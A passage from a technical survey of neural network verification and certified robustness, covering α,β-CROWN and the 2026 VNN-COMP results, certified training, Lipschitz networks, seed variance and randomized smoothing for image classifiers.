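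In the example, the split was easy to use because the input to the first ReLU is x itself. Deep in an image classifier, the input to a ReLU depends on thousands of pixels, and the assumption that the ReLU is on doesn't narrow the range of any single pixel. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, includes the assumption in the bound instead. Take the right half again, where y ≥ 0.1 + 0.5x, and suppose that the verifier cannot shorten the range of x. From −1 to 1, the minimum of this formula is −0.4. But x ≥ 0 in this half, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 leaves a true statement:

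y ≥ 0.1 + (0.5 − β)x

With β = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.1. The program uses gradient ascent to find good values of β and the slopes α. These calculations are all arithmetic on large arrays, so a graphics processor can work on many parts of the problem at once. Older methods solved a separate linear program for each part.

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines these techniques with cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. A team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign maintains the verifier.

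### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in July 2026, as it had in 2025. Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All entrants run on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with a graphics processor. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A guess therefore pays only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

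The organisers of a verification competition seldom know the correct answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. So a false proof can go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample.

The questions come in groups called benchmarks, and the best entrant on each benchmark receives 100 points, with the others in proportion. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400. These were the leading scores:

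| Verifier | Score | Questions solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN's total consisted of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. An entrant called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. On the collision-avoidance networks it proved 54 properties, against 139 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison overstates the value of splitting in general, because the creators of several benchmarks removed the questions that CROWN could answer by itself. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties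 and α,β-CROWN 121.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and included controllers, power-grid models, image classifiers and small transformers. Total scores for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because the 2025 competition had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked entrants. Results on individual benchmarks show the pace of progress better. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 2025 figures.

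| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit in 2026 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Power-grid models | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
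| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but the figures for TinyImageNet and the transformers barely changed. Many benchmarks also use new questions each year, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some other verifiers improved faster than the winner. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, went from 21% to 84% on a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming.

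Verification has become much faster over the longer term. The collision-avoidance benchmark uses the properties on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 questions in the benchmark, including those that Reluplex had failed to finish, taking at most about two minutes per question. α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains part of this drop from hours to seconds in nine years, but much better algorithms also contributed.

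### Vibecheck

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for programming in which a person tells an AI system what to build and leaves most of the code to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the code over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The program combines several published techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak think may be new.

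None of Vibecheck's answers in the regular track was ruled incorrect, while the winner had one incorrect answer. Vibecheck also finished far ahead of nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. Two months of AI-assisted work came close to the result of a large team that has developed its program for years. The task probably suited an AI system well, because the main methods were already published and earlier years' benchmarks provided thousands of practice questions. Bak also knows the field well as an organiser of the competition and the author of earlier verifiers.

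Vibecheck did not greatly extend what verifiers can do, however. It solved more questions than α,β-CROWN on only one of the 24 regular benchmarks, TinyImageNet, where the count was 178 to 177.

### What makes a network hard to verify

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, but only 123 of 200 on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Those transformers are simplified versions with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel could change by at most one brightness level out of 255. Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds are looser for such products than for a ReLU. One lower-ranked verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but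 the benchmark's creators had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark may not expose false proofs.

The size of the input region often matters more. If x in the worked example ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, the second ReLU would always be off, and intervals would prove the claim immediately. The wider range from −1 to 1 leaves both ReLUs undecided. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so in the worst case doubling the computing time allows only one more level of splitting. Among the properties that Reluplex tested on a single network, the only one it failed to settle covered a large region of inputs.

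Verifiers have achieved some impressive results on large networks because the input regions they checked were small. In one benchmark, classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters identify objects in a room from a robot's camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 questions, but in these questions the camera can move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Some of the VGG-16 questions likewise allow only one pixel to change.

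When a network has few inputs, a verifier can cover a much larger region by splitting the input ranges. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces only 32 boxes to check, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷². Controllers that take a handful of sensor readings are therefore the most promising candidates for proofs that cover every situation that might arise. For image classifiers, verifiers usually prove robustness around individual images, so each new image needs a new proof.

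Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify, so the difficulty of a proof depends partly on the parameters that training happens to produce. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to leave more of its ReLUs undecided without changing any output. On a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 questions, but PyRAT solved 78% and another verifier, Bright, solved 68%.

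Developers can take advantage of this by training networks that are easier to verify, but even these can take a long time to check. Kaulen trained six image classifiers for this purpose and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and these alone took the equivalent of 35 days on one machine. The share of runs without an answer was 6.6% for one classifier and 14.3% for a wider version of the same design.

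## Training networks so that they can be certified

Even adversarially trained networks are usually too hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 (written 2/255) in every pixel value. The classifier labelled 73% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Certified training changes how the network is trained so that a verifier can prove the finished network's robustness.

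### Why the bounds come out loose

Interval bounds show how the problem builds up. When a layer computes a weighted sum of intervals, the centre of the new interval is the weighted sum of the old centres. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so positive and negative weights never cancel there as they partly do in the centre.

Suppose each unit has 256 inputs and weights of about 1/16 in magnitude, half of them negative. Weights of roughly this size are common at the start of training because they keep signals from growing or fading. The half-width grows by a factor of 256/16 = 16, and the ReLUs remove about half of that, leaving a factor of about 8 per layer. After six layers, an uncertainty of 2/255 has grown to about 2,000, while the scores of two classes may differ by less than 10. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent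 this growth because its loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training images themselves.

Different parameters can give the same function much better bounds. In the previous section's example, y = 0.1 + relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), intervals gave a lower bound of −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1. This network has the same output for every x:

y = 0.6 − relu(0.5 − relu(x))

For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.6. These bounds are exact because x now appears only once, so the interval calculation doesn't ignore any dependence between terms. Certified training looks for parameters of this kind. On real tasks it usually has to change the function as well, which lowers accuracy.

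### Putting the bound into the loss

With two classes, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, an attack lowers it to 1, and interval bounds guarantee only that it stays above −3.

| Margin put into the loss | Loss |
|---|---|
| Unaltered image: 2 | 0.13 |
| Under attack: 1 | 0.31 |
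| Interval bound: −3 | 3.05 |

The true worst-case loss is between 0.31 and 3.05. Adversarial training reduces the lower bound. Interval bound training, which Sven Gowal and colleagues developed in 2018, reduces the upper bound. The upper bound is a formula in the network's parameters, so the training program can calculate its gradient and adjust the parameters to tighten it. The bounds are so loose at first that training has to start with a perturbation size of zero and increase it gradually.

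Training on interval bounds alone makes networks easy to verify but inaccurate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, therefore proposed a mixture called MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from the interval bound)

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. In the example above, the mixed loss is 0.34 for α = 0.01 and 1.68 for α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues got the best balance with α below 0.01 for changes of 2/255, and with α around 0.5 for 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective. A weight below 1% can still have a large effect because the interval loss is enormous when the bounds are loose.

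The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN provides the proof after training, and that proof is valid regardless of which loss was used to train the network.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, and CROWN's straight-line bounds are usually tighter. Even so, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods.

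Training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the parameters change. In the previous section's example, CROWN's choice between slopes of 0 and 1 for the first ReLU was a tie, and the two slopes gave bounds of −0.4 and −0.9. Adding a tiny constant to that ReLU's input changes the choice to 1, and subtracting it changes the choice to 0. The bound therefore jumps by 0.5 after a tiny change in one parameter, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Interval bounds have no such jumps. De Palma likewise attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity.

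Training with a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a better network. De Palma and colleagues compared several training losses with a close estimate of the worst-case loss, computed by branch and bound on 100 images. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness came from losses that overestimated the worst case. For perturbations of up to 8/255, they came from losses that underestimated it.

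But tighter bounds help in some settings. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned CROWN-IBP and plain interval training with equal care. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.8% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 59.9% certified accuracy, compared with 71.4% and 55.5% for plain intervals. At 8/255 it had no clear advantage, and it worked best when the CROWN part had almost disappeared by the end of training.

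### The price of a proof

Konstantin Kaulen trained MTL-IBP networks as classifiers for the 2026 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues give the networks' accuracies. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and allowed change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
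| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Images left undecided at the time limit count as uncertified. With unlimited time, the first network's certified accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wider network's anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, it is not known which network is more robust.

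Comparing networks of the same design gives the fairest measure of the accuracy lost by making a network certifiable. De Palma improved a certifiable network's accuracy by training it to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained network. The certified figures below cover the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10, and the others cover the whole test set.

| Training and allowed change | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
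|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified, 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

For perturbations of up to 2/255, the network can be proved robust on nearly two-thirds of the images, but its standard accuracy is about 7 points lower, which some applications could accept. At 8/255 the loss is 23 points, and the network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images.

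The gap in accuracy is even wider when the comparison is with the best networks of any design. Ordinary classifiers passed 99% on CIFAR-10 years ago, although attacks of 8/255 reduce their accuracy to about zero. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network classifies about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% under AutoAttack. Its larger size and extra training data explain part of its lead over certifiably trained networks. On easier tasks, the loss of accuracy is small. For handwritten digits, Kaulen and colleagues used plain interval training to obtain 98.5% standard accuracy and 94.0% certified accuracy against changes to every pixel of up to 30% of the full brightness range.

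Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method over 300 trials, plain interval training reached 35.35% certified accuracy, about the same as MTL-IBP's 35.27%, though its standard accuracy was about 3 points lower. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was ahead by about 9 points on both measures. Most published figures are somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose settings using the same test images on which they report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255.

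SortNet, an older design that Bohang Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% standard accuracy. Its structure limits how fast its output can change as the input changes, so certifying it requires no search.

### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. The one-bend function in the first section had a constant of 6, which gave its certified radius of 4/6.

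A classifier with several classes needs one more step. Suppose that an input change of L2 length r changes the whole list of scores by at most Kr, also in L2 length. An attacker wants to lower the right class's score by some amount a and raise a rival's by b, which reduces the margin by a + b. The limit on the scores means that a² + b² is at most (Kr)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at Kr/√2 each, and the margin then falls by √2·Kr. A margin of m over the runner-up therefore cannot reach zero until r is at least

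m / (√2·K)

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35, or about 90/255. Calculating it takes one run of the network, compared with up to 1,000 seconds of search per image in the MTL-IBP tests.

It is hard to find a small K that is valid for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid K, but if each of 20 layers can double the length of a change, the product is about a million. The true constant may be far smaller, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Designers avoid such a large product by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without altering its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1.

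An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality, and restoring it every time is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a very small rotation, which a few terms of a power series approximate well, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. It also replaces the usual image filters with shifts of the image. The paper proves that a single-channel filter with wrapped edges preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The network takes the absolute value of some of its signals instead of using ReLUs.

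These changes allowed LipNeXt to grow to 2 billion parameters, over ten times the size of the largest network in the verification competition.

| Images | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, L2 radius 36/255 | Certified, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% at 108/255 |
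| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | 22.4% at 1 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, and earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly on it. LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, it improves only slightly on the best earlier result of 40.7%, which was achieved with the help of generated training images. In tests with 400 of the classes, Hu and colleagues found that making networks wider kept improving results, but making them deeper than 64 layers did not raise certified accuracy further.

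The certified radii are small. A change of L2 length 1, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel value by less than one brightness level, although an attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels.

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's guarantee at an L2 radius of 108/255 also covers an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255 (the L2 radius divided by √3,072), which is almost the 2/255 used to test MTL-IBP. LipNeXt is therefore certified for nearly the same property on 55.8% of images, compared with 66.0% for MTL-IBP, but its standard accuracy is 9 points higher. It needed generated training images and a far larger network to reach these results.

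### How much depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. α,β-CROWN checked 100 images for each network and certified an average of 54% of them, with a standard deviation of 29 points across networks. For ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the size of the allowed change to the image.

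Certified training appears to give much more consistent results than ordinary training, which does nothing to control the bounds. De Palma repeated each main experiment four or six times, and the 95% confidence intervals for average certified accuracy were never wider than ±0.9 points. An improvement of several points is therefore unlikely to be luck, though one of half a point may be. Le and Cao found 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of less than 10 points without confidence intervals, and they conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. That goes too far, because their own networks had ordinary training.

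Choosing the best of ten seeds is not a dependable remedy for ordinary networks. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images, perhaps partly because 50 images are too few to rank such similar networks. A developer who retrains an ordinary network, even with the same data and settings, has to verify it again.

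## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or architecture. It does not need to track an allowed change through every layer, as branch and bound does, or impose strict design rules, as Lipschitz networks do. However, each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

The first guarantees for smoothing came from the mathematics of differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee with a larger radius and showed that the radius cannot be increased further without more information about the network.

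### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. A program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent class.

Random noise is nearly useless for finding an attacker's small change, as the linear example with 3,072 inputs showed. Smoothing doesn't contradict this, because its certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies. A tiny change to a single image may still switch the base classifier's answer, but it shifts every noisy copy by the same small amount, and the share of copies in each class can change only gradually.

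### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. Suppose that the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change of L2 length below R can alter the vote, where

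R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes considers an attacker who moves x a distance r. The points that the base classifier assigns to class A are unknown, except that they make up a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof must find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that these points could make up.

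Take any point, and let t be its distance from x measured along the direction of the attack. The ratio of its probability density in the shifted cloud to its density in the original one is

exp( r(t − r/2) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on t and rises with it. The worst base classifier therefore assigns to A the points with the lowest ratios, because they fill the share p_A of the original cloud while contributing as little as possible to the shifted one. These are the points with t below some cut-off, so the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack. Choosing points by their ratio is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard 1933 result about statistical tests.

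In the original cloud, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cut-off is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the shifted cloud its mean is r, and the share of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

A's worst-case share is above one half exactly when the attack length r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, an attack of length 1 can lower A's share from 99% to 63% at most, and no attack shorter than 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16 can remove A's majority.

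The worst-case classifier in the proof could exist, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares and the noise level alone. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the first section's example, the point (3, 1) lies 1.6 from the boundary. With σ = 1, the classifier outputs "yes" for 94.5% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.945) = 1.6. A deep network's boundary is curved, and the smoothed network may be robust well beyond the certified radius.

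### From samples to a radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certification algorithm estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used these steps and settings:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the answer A.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
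4. If the limit is above one half, report A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because A may have had the highest count in the first step partly by chance. If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower limit is 0.99 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16.

Even when all n noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius is modest, because the lower confidence limit on that label's probability is 0.001^(1/n), or about 1 − 6.9/n. This is the 3/n rule with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%.

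| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_A | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many noisy copies increases the certified radius by less than 0.3. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

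The 0.1% applies to each image, so on average at most one in 1,000 certificates will be wrong. A system in use can also classify an image without calculating a radius, which takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images; with 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain. Using the system in a car or a hospital therefore requires a plan for handling abstentions.

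### Changes to every pixel

The theorem gives an L2 radius, which becomes much smaller when converted to L-infinity for large images. A standard ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the radius shrinks by a factor of √150,528, or 388. An L2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.003, or 0.76/255, less than one brightness level. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the L-infinity radius to 1.25/255. To guarantee 8/255 with a lower limit of 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white.

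Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. In 2020 three groups found that, for L-infinity, no kind of noise avoids the problem in general.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) assume that the guarantee has to hold for every possible base classifier. The noise distribution must then overlap heavily with a copy of itself shifted by any allowed change, and a change of ε in every pixel is a shift of L2 length ε√d, where d is the number of inputs. They prove that the standard deviation of the noise has to grow in proportion to √d for 99% of the pixels. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so they call it almost optimal. But the minimum noise their theorem requires is far below what Gaussian smoothing needs. For a change of 8/255 per pixel to an ImageNet photograph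 and a lead of 50 percentage points in the vote, the theorem requires a typical standard deviation of at least 0.6, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) closes most of this gap for noise that is independent and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution in every pixel. The paper considers a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because much of it cancels, but an attacker who adds ε to every pixel moves the sum by εd. An ε of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote between two classes, the paper's limit for an ImageNet photograph is 2.3/255, only about three times what Gaussian noise guarantees.

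*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) has the broadest result. It shows that the largest useful L-infinity radius still shrinks as 1/√d for any noise distribution, including one that varies from image to image. The result assumes that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise, so a method with more information about the base classifier could do better. One such method is double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling and dimension reduction as possible solutions.

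High resolution by itself does less harm than these results might suggest, because large images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels stays recognisable at noise levels that make a 56 by 56 version unrecognisable. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels produces the smaller version and cuts the noise to a quarter. If the object is recognisable in the small version, the large one can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which gives it the same L-infinity radius as the small one.

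For L2 distance there is no comparable loss, because with Gaussian noise the limit on the radius is about 5σ in any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit that contains a factor of 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the factor multiplies the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise, and for Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√d, so the square roots cancel.

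Each pixel can also have its own noise level, as in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), which stretches the certified region along the noisier pixels. With σ = 0.25 for some pixels and 1 for others, a lower limit of 0.99 protects against changes of up to 0.58 confined to the first group, or up to 2.33 confined to the second. Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. But an attacker can choose the weakest direction, so the guaranteed L2 radius in this example is still 0.58.

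### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network misclassifies most very noisy images, so smoothing it gives no useful certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 49% were both correctly labeled and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of length 1, twice that radius, could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8.

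Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided special training by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. They used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. The program scales the noisy copy to match the model's training data, runs one denoising step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps, but a single step worked better here than the many-step procedure, which tends to add details that were not in the original photograph.

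The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, together about six times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) achieved the highest certified accuracies in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They kept the same denoiser but trained a smaller classifier on images with noise chosen because the denoiser handles it badly.

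| Method | Test images | Copies per image | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 83% | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoising with a retrained classifier, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each certified figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius. The standard accuracies are for the networks used at radius 0.5, and they drop to 44%, 60% and 68% for those used at radius 3. The 2025 figures come from 100 test images, so their margin of error is about 9 points. Their lead over the 2022 figures is therefore clear at radius 3 but could be due to chance at radius 0.5.

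These results are far ahead of the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network certified at radius 1, though that network needs no sampling.

On small images, smoothing is also competitive under L-infinity distance. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at that radius, with 91.2% standard accuracy. The best MTL-IBP network in the previous section certified 66.0% at 2/255, but its standard accuracy was only 83.5%. Part of the advantage comes from a classifier pretrained on a much larger image collection. With models trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues still reached 63.8% certified and 85.9% standard accuracy. Certified training is better for changes as large as 8/255, because smoothing would need an L2 radius of 1.74 to guarantee robustness to them, and Carlini and colleagues' certified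 accuracy had already fallen to about 36% at a radius of 1.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, a tenth as many, but much larger models. They report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, so a certificate took about 8 minutes if that figure is for a whole batch, or about 4 hours if it is for each copy. On CIFAR-10 their system processed 825 copies a second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies took about 2 minutes. All of these times are too long for a car that has to certify each camera frame as it drives.

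The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with little loss. The reduction in an image's certified radius depends on how many of the copies agree. If 90% agree at σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.63 with 100,000 copies and 0.56 with 1,000, a small loss for a hundredfold reduction in copies. With 100 copies it falls below 0.4. Images with near-unanimous votes lose more, as the earlier table shows, so using fewer copies is least attractive for the largest radii. Other researchers have developed adaptive sampling, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence to decide whether an image reaches a required radius.

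*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. The method treats most of the network as linear around the original image, calculates how the noise would spread through it, and samples from the resulting approximate distribution of class probabilities. This cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

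Sampling from the approximation weakens the guarantee, because the confidence limit then applies to the real vote only if the approximation is accurate enough. The noise is large, with a typical L2 length of 194 for an ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.5, and a network may be far from linear over such distances. The one-bend function in the first section is an example of a linear formula overstating a radius. For a safety case, fewer samples from the real network are a better basis than many from an approximation with no known error bound.

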